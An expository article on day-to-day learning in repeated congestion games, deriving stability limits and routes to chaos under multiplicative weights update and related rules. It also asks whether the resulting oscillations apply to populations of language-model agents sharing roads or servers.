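# Day-to-day learning in repeated congestion games, and whether its instability carries over to AI agents that share resources

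## Congestion games and repeated adjustment

In a congestion game, many users choose among shared resources, and the cost of each resource depends only on how many users choose it. The standard example is drivers choosing a route to work, where the cost is travel time, but the model also applies to messages crossing a network or jobs waiting on a server. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and proved that every such game has an equilibrium, a division of users among the resources in which nobody gains by switching alone.

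The proof does not show whether users who play the game every day will reach that division. If the bridge was slow yesterday and the tunnel was clear, each driver has a reason to take the tunnel today. If they all do, the tunnel jams, and tomorrow they have the same reason to go back to the bridge. Traffic researchers and game theorists have long studied such swings. The question now also applies to AI agents (programs that choose on a person's behalf), because many run on the same few models and may react to crowding in the same way.

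### Equilibrium and its cost

A round is one play of the game, such as one morning's commute. The load of an option is the number or share of users who choose it in a round. Day-to-day adjustment is the rule users follow to revise their choices after seeing earlier costs. The equilibrium split is the division of users at which nobody gains by switching alone. Its exact definition depends on whether a single user is large enough to affect costs.

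With finitely many users, each user's choice affects the load on a route. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007), a textbook chapter, compares a player's current travel time with the time the same player would have on another route after adding to its load. If no player would have a shorter trip by switching, the split is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose eleven drivers share two roads, and the travel time on each road, in minutes, equals the number of drivers on it. In equilibrium, six drivers take one road and five take the other. The six have a longer trip than the five, but none of them gains by switching, because the other road would then have six drivers and also take 6 minutes.

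For very large populations, theorists treat the users as a continuum in which each adds a negligible load, and equilibrium then requires equal costs. In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), the British traffic researcher Wardrop stated this condition in terms of journey times, which must be the same on every route in use and shorter than a lone vehicle would need on any unused route. He thought the condition was likely to hold in practice because he assumed that "traffic will tend to settle down into an equilibrium situation". That assumption is about what drivers do over time, which the condition itself does not describe.

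Equilibrium also need not be efficient. Social cost is the sum of all users' costs. *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009; first presented in 1999) defines the price of anarchy as the social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, one route always costs 1, and the other costs x, the share of traffic on it. The second route never costs more than the first, so at equilibrium everyone takes it, at a cost of 1 each. Sending half the traffic down each route would lower the average cost to 3/4, the minimum possible, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

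Roughgarden shows that no continuum game with cost functions of the form ax + b does worse than that. With finitely many players and the same kind of cost function, the ratio can reach 5/2. His example has four players on a triangle of roads, where one equilibrium costs 4 in total and another costs 10. These bounds compare equilibria with the optimum, so a planner can learn little from them about users who never reach an equilibrium.

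### Ten users on two roads

Ten users choose between two roads, A and B, and the travel time on each road again equals the number of users on it. The equilibrium split is 5:5, where each user's travel time is 5 and switching alone would raise it to 6. This split also minimizes total travel time, so Pigou's kind of inefficiency does not arise here.

Start from 6:4. Each of the six users on road A pays 6 and would pay 5 on road B. If one of them moves, the split becomes 5:5 and nobody else has a reason to follow. Rosenthal's potential function explains why a process of this kind always stops. For each road, add up what its users would have paid had they arrived one after another, up to the present load, and then add the roads together. In symbols, with nₑ users on road e and cₑ(j) the cost of that road when j users are on it:

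Φ = Σₑ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(nₑ)]

At 6:4 the potential is (1+2+3+4+5+6) + (1+2+3+4) = 31. At 5:5 it is 15 + 15 = 30.

When one user moves from road A to road B, the sum for A loses its last term, which equals the user's old cost on A, and the sum for B gains a term equal to the user's new cost on B. The potential therefore changes by the same amount as the user's own cost, here a fall of 1. Every move that benefits the mover lowers the potential, so the users can never return to an arrangement they have left. Because there are finitely many arrangements, the moves must end, and they can end only at an equilibrium, where nobody gains from another move. Even from the worst start, with all ten users on road A, five moves are enough to reach equilibrium, as the potential falls from 55 through 46, 39, 34 and 31 to 30.

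The argument holds for any number of roads and any cost functions, provided every user adds the same load. If users add different loads, there may be no equilibrium at all. Roughgarden gives an example of a network with two players, one routing twice as much traffic as the other, where no pair of routes is stable.

Each of the six users on road A correctly calculates that moving alone would reduce their congestion from 6 to 5. But when all six move in the same round, the split becomes 0:10 and everyone faces congestion of 10. In the next round, each of the ten sees that moving alone to the empty road would reduce this to 1, so all ten move, and they keep switching roads together every round.

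| Round | One user moves at a time | Average cost | Potential | All who would gain move together | Average cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6:4 | 5.2 | 31 | 6:4 | 5.2 | 31 |
| 1 | 5:5 | 5 | 30 | 0:10 | 10 | 55 |
| 2 | 5:5 | 5 | 30 | 10:0 | 10 | 55 |
| 3 | 5:5 | 5 | 30 | 0:10 | 10 | 55 |

This is simultaneous revision, in which many users change their choice in the same round without seeing the others' changes. The potential falls by exactly one mover's gain only if everyone else stays put. Six separate gains of 1 would add up to a fall from 31 to 25, but no split of ten users has a potential below 30. Rosenthal's function therefore guarantees convergence only when users make improving moves one at a time. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) gives an example in which convergence fails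 with just two agents. They start on the same road, each picks the best reply to the other's last choice, and they switch roads together forever.

Whether simultaneous revision ends this way depends largely on how many users respond. From a 6:4 split, one user switching makes the split even, two reverse it to 4:6, and three overshoot to 3:7, which is worse than the start. Users who revise together can still settle if few enough of them react to each day's difference. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) proves that overshooting sets in above a certain total demand when users follow multiplicative weights update, a learning rule that multiplies each option's probability by a factor that falls with its latest cost. On two identical roads with a continuum of users, the price of anarchy is exactly 1, but the average cost over time can approach twice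 the optimum, the same factor as in the table. If ten users ignored yesterday's traffic and each flipped a coin every morning, their average cost would be 5.5.

AI agents choosing between two servers can behave in a very similar way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave one job each to 16 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The agents chose between two simulated servers, A with room for six jobs per round and B with room for two. When a shared report listed the previous round's requests, all 16 agents went to A, the ten that A turned away all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all returned to A. All twelve groups did this. With the report hidden, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the groups finished sooner. The set-up differs slightly from the textbook game because crowding creates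 a risk of rejection and agents leave once their job is done, but the agents still switch together in the same way.

### What "repeated" means for an AI agent

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in reply to a prompt. A language-model agent is a program that chooses its actions by querying such a model with a text description of the situation. Commercial agents are usually more elaborate. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that combine a model with tools, memory and reasoning to carry out tasks of many steps.

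The program can be very simple in congestion experiments. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 50 commuters on two roads in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. They called one fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini separately for each commuter. Each prompt contained the rules of the game, a mild trait describing how much the commuter minded delay, the commuter's own road and travel time on each of the previous five days and, in some conditions, a traffic bulletin.

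The model stays fixed between rounds in such an experiment and only the prompt changes, so whatever looks like learning is the model's response to a few lines of history. The theory relies on a learning rate, which measures how strongly the cost difference in one round changes the choice probabilities in the next. A fixed model has no such number in its code, so an experimenter has to infer it from the model's choices, and rewording the prompt may change it.

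Agents can also learn between rounds in a stricter sense, when an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters or the agent's strategy after each outcome. The learning rate is then an actual setting, and the mathematical results apply most directly. Deployed agents rarely learned this way when Pan and colleagues studied them between April and November 2025. In that study, 70% of teams prompted off-the-shelf models without tuning their parameters.

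Developers create a slower kind of repetition when they replace one model version with the next, with each round lasting months. A new version may react differently to the same history, and every agent that moves to it changes at once. Seventeen of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues examined through interviews used proprietary models, and ten teams named Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, so a single release can reach many agents. Some teams unintentionally reduce the effect by keeping an old version running because the new one breaks their workflows. These rounds form a feedback loop only if crowding under one version influences the next, for instance through its training data.

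### Three questions about transfer

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list "destabilising dynamics" among seven risk factors for populations of AI agents. They say that agents that adapt to one another can fall into feedback loops, cycles or chaos, and that the problem may grow if a few models make the decisions for a vast number of agents. They knew of no chaotic dynamics in the frontier systems of early 2025, but suggested that regulators might need to stagger model updates in the most important systems. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, warns of AI-managed electric vehicles overloading charging slots. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) connects the concern to the El Farol problem, in which people decide separately whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too crowded.

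Whether the theory carries over to AI agents involves three questions that need different evidence. The most basic is whether AI populations fail to settle at all. Comparing loads with the equilibrium split answers this. In the two-road experiment of Ezaki and colleagues, populations failed to settle when agents knew only their own travel times. One population's split between the roads went from 21:29 to 29:21 and then to 2:48, and across the ten runs almost every agent changed roads every morning. The average trip took 96 minutes, against 60 at an even split. The ten-user example predicts this kind of swing, which is a regular alternation and far from chaotic.

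A population can also fail to settle for reasons other than overshooting, which is the mechanism in the ten-user example and goes away when fewer users respond to each day's difference. Ezaki and colleagues also tried a bulletin that named the less crowded road and warned that many drivers were likely to switch to it. About 96% of the agents then used the same road, few of them ever moved, and the average trip took 95 minutes. This is persistent concentration, in which most users stay on the crowded option although they would be better off switching. Average travel time barely distinguishes it from the alternating case, where trips took 96 minutes. The remedies probably differ, because slowing down the agents' reactions can calm an oscillation but does nothing for agents that hardly react to the empty road.

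Deployed agents overshoot together only if they draw on the same limited capacity, learn of its recent load and choose at about the same time, and if no scheduler, price or human operator spreads them out first. An experiment with 50 calls to one model meets all these conditions by design, but deployed systems may lack several of them. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of agents executed at most ten steps before a human intervened, which gives a single run little opportunity to react to congestion it helped cause. However, thousands of people could still start the same agent at eight every morning.

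## Theory: when adjustment on two roads overshoots

In the ten-user example, every driver who stood to gain switched roads at once. Under most learning rules, drivers adjust more gradually, so one who finds road A slow today becomes only a little less likely to take it tomorrow. Gradual adjustment brings a small population to the equilibrium split but fails for a large one. For two roads, a short calculation gives the population size at which it fails.

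Palaiopanos and colleagues studied two agents in 2017, following a remark Ioannis Avramopoulos made about large populations in 2016. They found one game in which multiplicative weights update leads to permanent alternation and another in which it leads to chaos. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2018), in *Family of Chaotic Maps from Game Theory*, then showed that two agents on unequal roads can behave chaotically whenever they react strongly enough, so the second game was not a special case. In 2019 the same four authors replaced the two agents with a large population, in the model described below.

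### From travel times to a map

Suppose N users choose between roads A and B, and a share x of them takes A. Travel time is αNx on A and βN(1 − x) on B, where α and β are the times each additional user adds on A and B. The two travel times are equal when x = β/(α + β), the equilibrium split, written b. If each user adds 0.3 seconds on A and 0.7 seconds on B, 70% of users take A at equilibrium.

The equilibrium split does not depend on N. It also minimizes total travel time, so the price of anarchy is 1 and any extra travel time in this model comes from users failing to settle at that split.

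Every user takes road A with the same probability, which is also the share x because the population is large. After each round, users learn the travel times on both roads. Multiplicative weights update then multiplies each road's probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's travel time, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The learning rate ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01 and time in seconds, each extra second lowers a road's probability by about 1% before rescaling.

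The rule is easier to follow in terms of odds, the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Each round multiplies the odds by (1 − ε) to the power of the difference in travel times, which is αNx − βN(1 − x) = (α + β)N(x − b). If we collect the constants into one number,

a = (α + β) N ln(1/(1 − ε)),

the odds shrink by the factor exp(a(x − b)) whenever A is more crowded than at equilibrium, and grow correspondingly when it is less crowded. Converting the odds back into a share gives the response function, the map from one round's load to the next:

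x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

Two parameters remain: the equilibrium split b, which describes how the roads compare, and a, which combines the steepness of the costs, the size of the population and the learning rate. Only the product of these three matters, so ten times as many users learning about a tenth as fast produce the same sequence of loads.

### The stability limit

Suppose the load is slightly above equilibrium, by a small gap d. The rule lowers the logarithm of the odds by ad. Near b, a small change in the log odds moves the share by b(1 − b) times as much, so the gap in the next round is

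d′ = [1 − ab(1 − b)] d

The expression in brackets is the slope of the map at equilibrium. If it lies between 0 and 1, the gap shrinks each round and the load approaches equilibrium from one side. Between −1 and 0, the users overshoot each time, but by less than before, and the swings die out. Below −1, each overshoot is larger than the last. The equilibrium therefore stops attracting nearby loads when

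a > 2/(b(1 − b))

The limit is 8 for equal roads (b = 0.5), about 9.5 for b = 0.7, and about 22 for b = 0.9.

With a learning rate of 0.01 and α + β = 1, the limit for equal roads is about 796 users. The table shows three populations that differ only in size, each starting with 60% of users on road A.

| Round | 199 users (a = 2) | 597 users (a = 6) | 995 users (a = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
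| 1 | 55.1% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 52.6% | 52.4% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 81.0% |
| 5 | 50.3% | 49.7% | 16.1% |
| 6 | 50.2% | 50.2% | 85.1% |
| 7 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 14.6% |

Users in every population respond to each second of delay in the same way, but a 60:40 split makes road A 100 seconds slower than road B in the largest population and 20 seconds slower in the smallest.

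The slope describes only how the load responds to small disturbances. For equal roads, Chotibut and colleagues proved in 2018 that the load reaches equilibrium from any starting point except the two extremes if a is at most 8. For unequal roads, they proved this only up to a = 4 and conjectured that it holds up to the stability limit. In *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) studied a wide family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights update. Under these rules, users weigh the accumulated cost of each option against a penalty for extreme choices. They found that a stable equilibrium and chaos can coexist in the same game, so a population may recover from every small disturbance but never settle after a large one.

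### Equal roads alternate

When a passes 8 on equal roads, a cycle of two loads replaces the equilibrium as the state that attracts the population. Mathematicians call this change a period doubling, because a pattern that repeated every round now repeats every two. The two loads are σ and 1 − σ, where σ is the solution below one half of

(σ/(1 − σ))² = exp(a(σ − 0.5))

At a = 10 the solutions are about 14.5% and 85.5%, which the last column of the table is approaching. The first example of Palaiopanos and colleagues cycles between the same values. Their two agents needed a learning rate of 0.99995 to produce this cycle, on costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, while a population of 995 produces it with a learning rate of 0.01.

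The swings grow quickly once the number of users passes the limit. With 804 users, only 1% more than the limit, the load alternates between about 41% and 59%. With 1,990 users it alternates between 0.7% and 99.3%, close to the 0:10 and 10:0 of the ten-user example. On equal roads, the long-run behavior never gets more complicated than this alternation. Chotibut and colleagues show that for any a above 8, every starting load strictly between 0 and 1 converges to the two-round cycle, apart from a countable set of exceptions that land exactly on the equilibrium.

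### Unequal roads become chaotic

On unequal roads, the instability also begins with a two-round cycle. For b = 0.7 and a = 12, the load alternates between about 94% and 46%. At a ≈ 12.9, this cycle becomes unstable and a four-round cycle replaces it. At a = 13.5, for example, the load repeats the sequence 53%, 92%, 37%, 98%. Cycles of eight, sixteen and more rounds follow, each after a smaller increase in a than the last, until the load no longer repeats.

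Many other maps follow this route to chaos, including the logistic map that biologists use to model animal populations. In all of them, the ratio between successive gaps approaches Feigenbaum's constant, about 4.669. Chotibut and colleagues measured the ratio for the two-road map by holding a fixed and varying b, and their result agrees with the constant to four digits.

Unequal roads behave differently partly because the log odds rise and fall by different amounts. If nearly everyone is on road A, the log odds fall by about a(1 − b) in the next round. If nearly everyone is on B, they rise by about ab. On equal roads these steps are the same size, so a step down cancels a step up and the population is back where it started after two rounds. With b = 0.75, the upward step is three times as large as the downward one, so one step each way does not bring the population back to where it started.

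The 2018 paper turns this into a short proof. The proof assumes b < 1/2 (otherwise, the names of the roads can be swapped) and starts from a load x₀ with 3b − 1 < x₀ < b.

1. Because x₀ is below equilibrium, the next load x₁ is higher. If a is large enough, x₁ is close to 1.
2. The first three loads then add up to more than 3b. Since each load lowers the log odds by a(x − b), the log odds after three rounds are lower than at the start, so x₃ < x₀.
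3. The load has therefore risen after one round and fallen below its starting value after three. A known theorem about continuous maps of an interval says that this pattern forces a cycle of exactly three rounds to exist somewhere.

On equal roads, 3b − 1 equals b, so there is no room for such a starting load.

Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that if a continuous map of an interval has a cycle of three rounds, it has cycles of every length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points that never settle into any cycle. The paths from any two of these points repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other, but always separate again. The existence of such a set is called Li–Yorke chaos.

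In the second example of Palaiopanos and colleagues, with a = 24 and b = 0.75, the load on road A starts at 60% and then moves to 98%, 17%, 100%, 99.8%, 58%, 99%, 21% and so on, with no visible pattern. If a second population starts from 60.1%, the two stay fairly close for about ten rounds. But in round 13, the first has 60% of its users on road A and the second has 99%. One round later, the figures are 98% and 30%. Forecasting the load two weeks ahead would therefore require knowing today's load to much better than a tenth of a percentage point.

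The theorem applies only once a is "sufficiently large", and it does not give the threshold. It guarantees that chaotic paths exist, but not that a typical population follows one. Between the chaotic ranges of a, there are ranges in which a regular cycle attracts most starting loads. For some values of a, two such cycles coexist. Chotibut and colleagues give an example at b = 0.61 in which the starting load determines which cycle the population ends up in, and the two cycles have different average costs.

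The 2019 paper also proves that chaos appears at high enough demand for any number of parallel roads with linear costs, except for two identical roads. Three identical roads can be chaotic because any two of them together act as a single road that carries two thirds of the traffic at equilibrium, so the system behaves like two unequal roads. Adding roads still raises the stability limit. If all roads are identical, the same slope calculation gives a limit of about 398 users per road at the learning rate used above, however many roads there are.

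### The average load looks normal

Even when the load swings or moves chaotically, its average over time converges to the equilibrium split. For example, the loads in the four-round cycle above (53%, 92%, 37% and 98%) average 70%, which is the equilibrium split.

The proof is short. Each round lowers the log odds by a(x − b), so after T rounds they have fallen by a times the sum of the gaps x − b. The map pushes the load away from both 0 and 1, which keeps the log odds within fixed bounds. The sum of the gaps therefore stays bounded too, so the average gap, which is that sum divided by T, goes to zero as T grows.

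An operator who records only each road's average travel time will therefore miss the instability. With the 995 users on two equal roads, each adding half a second to the travel time on their road, every trip takes 249 seconds at equilibrium. In the two-round cycle, each road takes 425 seconds in one round and 72 in the next, so its average is still 249 seconds. But 85.5% of users are on the slow road in every round, so the average trip takes 374 seconds, about 1.5 times the optimum.

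Two formulas connect this waste to the variance of the load, meaning the long-run average of (x − b)². For α + β = 1:

average cost / optimal cost = 1 + variance / (b(1 − b))

average regret = N × variance

Regret is how much longer a user's trips took than they would have taken on the better single road. In the example, the variance is 0.126, so the regret is about 125 seconds per trip. A single user who ignored the information and took road A every morning would save that much, because the average time on road A is still 249 seconds.

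The cost formula also implies that with linear costs the ratio never exceeds 2, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with average b has variance at most b(1 − b). On equal roads, the ratio approaches 2 as the population grows. The four-round cycle on unequal roads has a cost of about 1.31 times the optimum, less than the plain alternation at a = 10, so a more irregular load does not necessarily have a higher cost.

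When travel times rise more steeply with load, the average load can drift away from the equilibrium split. Chotibut and colleagues show that if both travel times grow as the same power of the load, the roads still have equal average travel times. Users who compared long-run averages would therefore have no reason to prefer either road, which helps explain why the swings persist.

### Why price-of-anarchy bounds do not help

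The price of anarchy on these roads is 1, but the users in the example lose 50% because they never reach the equilibrium to which the bound applies.

Tim Roughgarden showed in 2009 that in congestion games and some others, the standard bounds on inefficiency also hold for users who never settle, as long as their average regret goes to zero. Multiplicative weights update achieves this, but only if the learning rate shrinks over time. Above the stability limit, a fixed learning rate keeps average regret at N times the variance.

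Shrinking the learning rate eventually works, but it can take a very long time. Suppose the 995 users set ε to 1/√t in round t. The equilibrium becomes stable once ε falls to about 0.008, which takes about 15,600 rounds, or 43 years of daily commuting. Twice as many users need about four times as long. Chotibut and colleagues point out that if the population grows in proportion to √t, the system can remain chaotic forever.

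Many proofs avoid the problem by dividing all costs by the worst possible cost, so that they lie between 0 and 1. In practice, users then divide their learning rate by the travel time they would face if the whole city took the same road. Chotibut and colleagues object that regret then looks small only because it is measured against the worst possible traffic jam. They also cite simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights update did not settle even there, and it did worse than a simple greedy rule.

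*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to steeper costs, using two identical roads on which travel time grows as the p-th power of the load. Here a is Nᵖ ln(1/(1 − ε)), and the equilibrium is stable when a is below 2ᵖ⁺¹/p. For p = 1 this limit is 4 rather than the earlier papers' 8, because their a includes an extra factor of α + β, which is 2 here. Above the limit the population again ends up alternating between two loads, and for large a its average cost approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum, or 16 times for p = 4. The price of anarchy over all networks with costs of degree p grows only about as fast as p/ln p.

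Steeper costs also make the population size matter more. At p = 4, doubling the number of users multiplies a by 16. There is always a learning rate that would make the users converge quickly, but finding it requires knowing the total population and the exact shape of the cost function. Piliouras and colleagues argue that independent users cannot be expected to coordinate on such a rate and will react to the delays they actually experience. This is a reasonable view of commuters, but it is less obviously true of software agents, whose developer could in principle set one learning rate for all of them.

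The same paper finds that the classic bounds can also be too pessimistic. The four-player triangle of roads, which Awerbuch and colleagues published in 2005, reaches the ratio of 5/2. Under a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights update, users who start near this game's bad equilibrium stay there for a while and then move towards the good one. The game's high price of anarchy therefore comes from a state where learning users would almost never remain.

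### How much depends on the assumptions

Chaos occurs under more than one learning rule, but not under all of them. Piliouras and colleagues also find it on unequal roads under projected gradient descent, a standard optimization method that changes the probabilities by an amount proportional to the cost difference. However, Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that a close variant of multiplicative weights update converges in every congestion game, even if users have different learning rates. The variant multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost instead of (1 − ε) to the power of the cost. The strongest version of the result assumes that the rule's resting points are isolated.

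However, the convergent rule requires the factor 1 − ε × cost to stay positive, so ε must be smaller than 1 divided by the highest possible cost. When travel times grow with the population, every user must learn more slowly as the population grows. On two equal roads with a large population, this limit keeps the slope of the map between 0 and 1, so the load never overshoots. The unstable rule does not adjust to the worst-case cost in this way.

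The model also assumes that all users start with the same probabilities. With two agents, the cycles and chaos occur only if this holds. The 2018 paper proves that if the starting probabilities differ at all, the two agents eventually settle on different roads. The 2019 paper's extension to N separate agents also assumes a common start, and that agents see the expected cost of each road. The same map then applies, with N − 1 in place of N. Human drivers are unlikely to start out identical, but many copies of one language model with the same prompt might come close. All users in the model also learn at the same rate and never forget an old cost, and relaxing either assumption changes the calculation.

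The role of population size needs the most care when applying the result elsewhere. More users destabilize the model because travel time depends on the number of users on a road, so a 60:40 split among 995 people creates a larger difference than the same split among 199. If costs depend only on the share of users, N disappears from the formula:

a = (α + β) ln(1/(1 − ε))

This would be the case if a cloud provider doubled the capacity of two server clusters whenever the number of jobs doubled. A system with a million users would then be as stable as one with a thousand, and only the slope of the cost function and the learning rate would matter. In both versions, α + β (times N in the original one) is how much the cost difference changes when everyone switches from one option to the other. At a learning rate of 0.01 per second, two equal options become unstable when that amount exceeds about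 796 seconds. This can happen with many users on roads of fixed capacity, or with a few users on roads where each additional user adds a lot of travel time.

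## Theory: timing, memory and diversity

Real users may reconsider only on some days, forget old delays or learn at different rates. Some of these departures from the two-road model raise the stability limit and others lower it. A few change the behavior beyond the limit from chaos to a regular swing, or the reverse.

### When only some users reconsider

In 1984 the mathematician Michael Smith published a model in which drivers leave a slower route for a faster one at a rate proportional to the difference in travel time. Time runs continuously in this model, so travel times change as soon as anyone switches. Smith proved that traffic reaches equilibrium if the travel time on each road rises with its traffic. He did so by showing that a measure of how much time drivers could still save by switching keeps falling, much as Rosenthal's potential falls when users move one at a time.

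Joel Horowitz, writing in the same year, divided time into separate days. His drivers choose between two roads using a weighted average of past travel times, with some randomness. Horowitz found that traffic may settle at the equilibrium, swing around it forever or settle somewhere else, depending on how drivers form their averages. Ennio Cascetta (1989) treated daily traffic as a random process. A finite number of travellers who choose partly by chance never produce exactly the same load every day, so at most the distribution of loads is stable in the long run. He and Giulio Cantarella later distinguished two habits that slow a population's adjustment, reconsidering only on some days and averaging experience over many days.

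A short calculation shows what the first habit does. Suppose a random fraction p of users reconsiders each day and everyone else repeats yesterday's choice. If f is the response function of those who reconsider, the load becomes

x′ = (1 − p)x + p f(x)

Let m be the slope of f at equilibrium. A small gap d between the load and the equilibrium split then becomes

d′ = [1 − p(1 − m)] d

For multiplicative weights update, m is 1 − ab(1 − b), so the expression in brackets is 1 − pab(1 − b). Near equilibrium, letting half the users reconsider therefore has the same effect as halving a, and the stability limit on a rises from 2/(b(1 − b)) to 2/(pb(1 − b)).

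If a random half of the 995 users on equal roads (a = 10) reconsiders each day, the load on road A goes from 60% to 47.8%, then 50.6%, then 49.9%, instead of swinging more widely each day. The equilibrium is stable as long as fewer than 80% of the users reconsider on the same day.

Inertia works less well when users respond very sharply. If everyone who reconsiders takes yesterday's faster road, as in the ten-user example, the load on two equal roads never settles. In a large population, each road's share of users ends up alternating between 1/(2 − p) and the remainder, where p is the fraction who reconsider each day. With half the users reconsidering, the split alternates between 67:33 and 33:67. With a tenth reconsidering, the swings are smaller but persist, between about 53:47 and 47:53.

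The users who reconsider also have to be a different random group each day. If all users revise together every fifth day, an average of one fifth still revise per day, but they overshoot just as far as if they all revised daily. They may even overshoot further, because under multiplicative weights update they would add up five days of delays before acting, which divides the stability limit on a by five.

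Averaging has a similar effect to inertia. Suppose users give weight w to the latest day and 1 − w to their earlier average, and the log odds of taking road A are −k times the averaged gap between its load and the equilibrium split. On equal roads, the equilibrium is stable if

k < 4(2/w − 1)

The limit is 4 for users who look only at yesterday, 12 for w = 0.5 and 76 for w = 0.1. Exactly the same limits apply if only a fraction w of users reconsiders each day and those users look only at yesterday. Near equilibrium, having everyone react a tenth as much to each day's news has the same effect as having a tenth of the users react fully.

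### Acting on old reports

Drivers and programs often rely on a shared report, such as a traffic bulletin or a list of server loads, that may be out of date. Michael Mitzenmacher (2000) analysed ways to assign arriving jobs to servers using a board of queue lengths that is updated only at intervals. If each job goes to the server with the shortest posted queue, all jobs that arrive before the next update go to the same server. Picking two servers at random and sending the job to the one with the shorter posted queue works much better over a wide range of delays. Once the board is old enough, even choosing a single server at random works better than choosing the shortest posted queue.

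Simon Fischer and Berthold Vöcking (2005) studied the same problem on road networks. Their drivers reconsider at random moments, on average once per unit of time, and the board shows travel times up to T units old. If drivers always move to the route that looks fastest, traffic can oscillate however often the board is updated. With two identical roads, a fraction e^(−T) of the drivers on the road posted as slower have not reconsidered by the next update, and the rest have switched to the other road. Each road's share of the traffic ends up swinging between 1/(1 + e^(−T)) and e^(−T)/(1 + e^(−T)). The peak share is 52.5% for T = 0.1, 73% for T = 1 and 95% for T = 3.

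This is the inertia formula again, where p = 1 − e^(−T) is the share of users who reconsider while a report is current. A report's age in minutes therefore matters less than how many people act on it before the next one appears. If few drivers have acted on a day-old report, it does little harm, but a report only a few seconds old can cause a full swing if every program reads it at once.

Fischer and Vöcking proved that traffic converges if drivers switch cautiously. Suppose a driver who samples another route at random switches with a probability of at most v times the time it would save. Let s be the steepest rise in travel time with load on any road segment, and D the largest number of segments in a route. Convergence is then certain if

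T ≤ 1/(4Dvs)

If travel times rise twice as steeply with traffic, reports must be half as old or drivers half as quick to switch to meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. On two equal roads that drivers sample with equal probability, reports can be 16 times as old as the condition allows before small disturbances start to grow, according to the slope calculation.

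### Other ways of learning

Multiplicative weights update is one of the follow-the-regularized-leader rules, which penalize extreme choices. Bielawski and colleagues showed in 2021 that the stability limit for every rule in this family is twice the curvature (second derivative) of its penalty at the equilibrium split. A penalty that discourages near-certain choices more strongly therefore makes the population more stable. The log-barrier penalty raises the limit from 8 to 16 on equal roads, and from 9.5 to about 26 for b = 0.7.

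With any smooth penalty covered by the theorem, high enough demand still leads to chaos on unequal roads and alternation on equal ones. The same paper settles the question that the 2018 work on two agents left open for unequal roads. It shows that under multiplicative weights update or the log-barrier penalty, the load converges from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1 at any demand up to the stability limit.

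That guarantee does not hold for every penalty. In one example with b = 0.61, the equilibrium attracts nearby loads until a reaches about 3.28, but chaos already appears at about 3.15.

A shrinking learning rate restores stability only if demand grows slowly enough. With a learning rate of 1/√t and constant demand, the 995 users needed about 43 years to reach stability. If their number grows by 2% a year, a falls to about 17 after 25 years and then rises, so it never gets down to 8. Growth of slightly more than 0.4% a year is enough to keep the equilibrium unstable forever.

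Users may also copy one another instead of tracking costs. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski, 2024) studies large populations that choose between two actions, where each action's payoff falls as more people choose it. This has the same structure as two roads with linear travel times. Under the best-known imitation rule, a user looks at another user at random and, if that user has a higher payoff, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference.

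Such populations converge in continuous time. In discrete time, whether they converge depends on δ, the length of a round, because more people switch before payoffs change when rounds are longer. Near equilibrium, imitation has the same stability limit as multiplicative weights update, with *a* replaced by δ times the steepness of the payoff difference.

Beyond the limit, imitation can be less predictable. Bielawski and colleagues find that chaos is inevitable under imitation when the two actions offer similar gains, which corresponds to nearly equal roads, whereas on equal roads multiplicative weights update just alternates. They also construct rules without imitation, in which users compare the two payoffs directly, and these become chaotic once δ is large enough. They had to design these somewhat artificial rules for the purpose, but a slight modification of the standard rule is enough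 to make imitation chaotic.

### Forgetting

Under multiplicative weights update, a delay from years ago counts as much as yesterday's. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, let users discard a fraction σ of their accumulated experience each round before adding the latest costs. If L is the log odds of taking road A, the rule becomes

L′ = (1 − σ)L − a(x − b)

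With σ = 0 this is the original map, and with σ = 1 users remember only the last round. On equal roads the stability limit is

a = 4(2 − σ)

so it falls from 8 with full memory to 4 with none. Forgetting therefore makes the equilibrium easier to destabilise. This agrees with the result for averaging, since the two models are the same map with w = σ and a = σk. The benefit of a long memory is much larger in the averaging version because users who average over more days also give each new day less weight.

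Forgetting has the opposite effect on chaos. When the roads are unequal, the upward and downward steps of the log odds differ in size. Forgetting also removes a fixed fraction of the log odds each round, so a large value loses more than a small one. This loss can offset the difference between the steps, which makes a regular two-round cycle possible.

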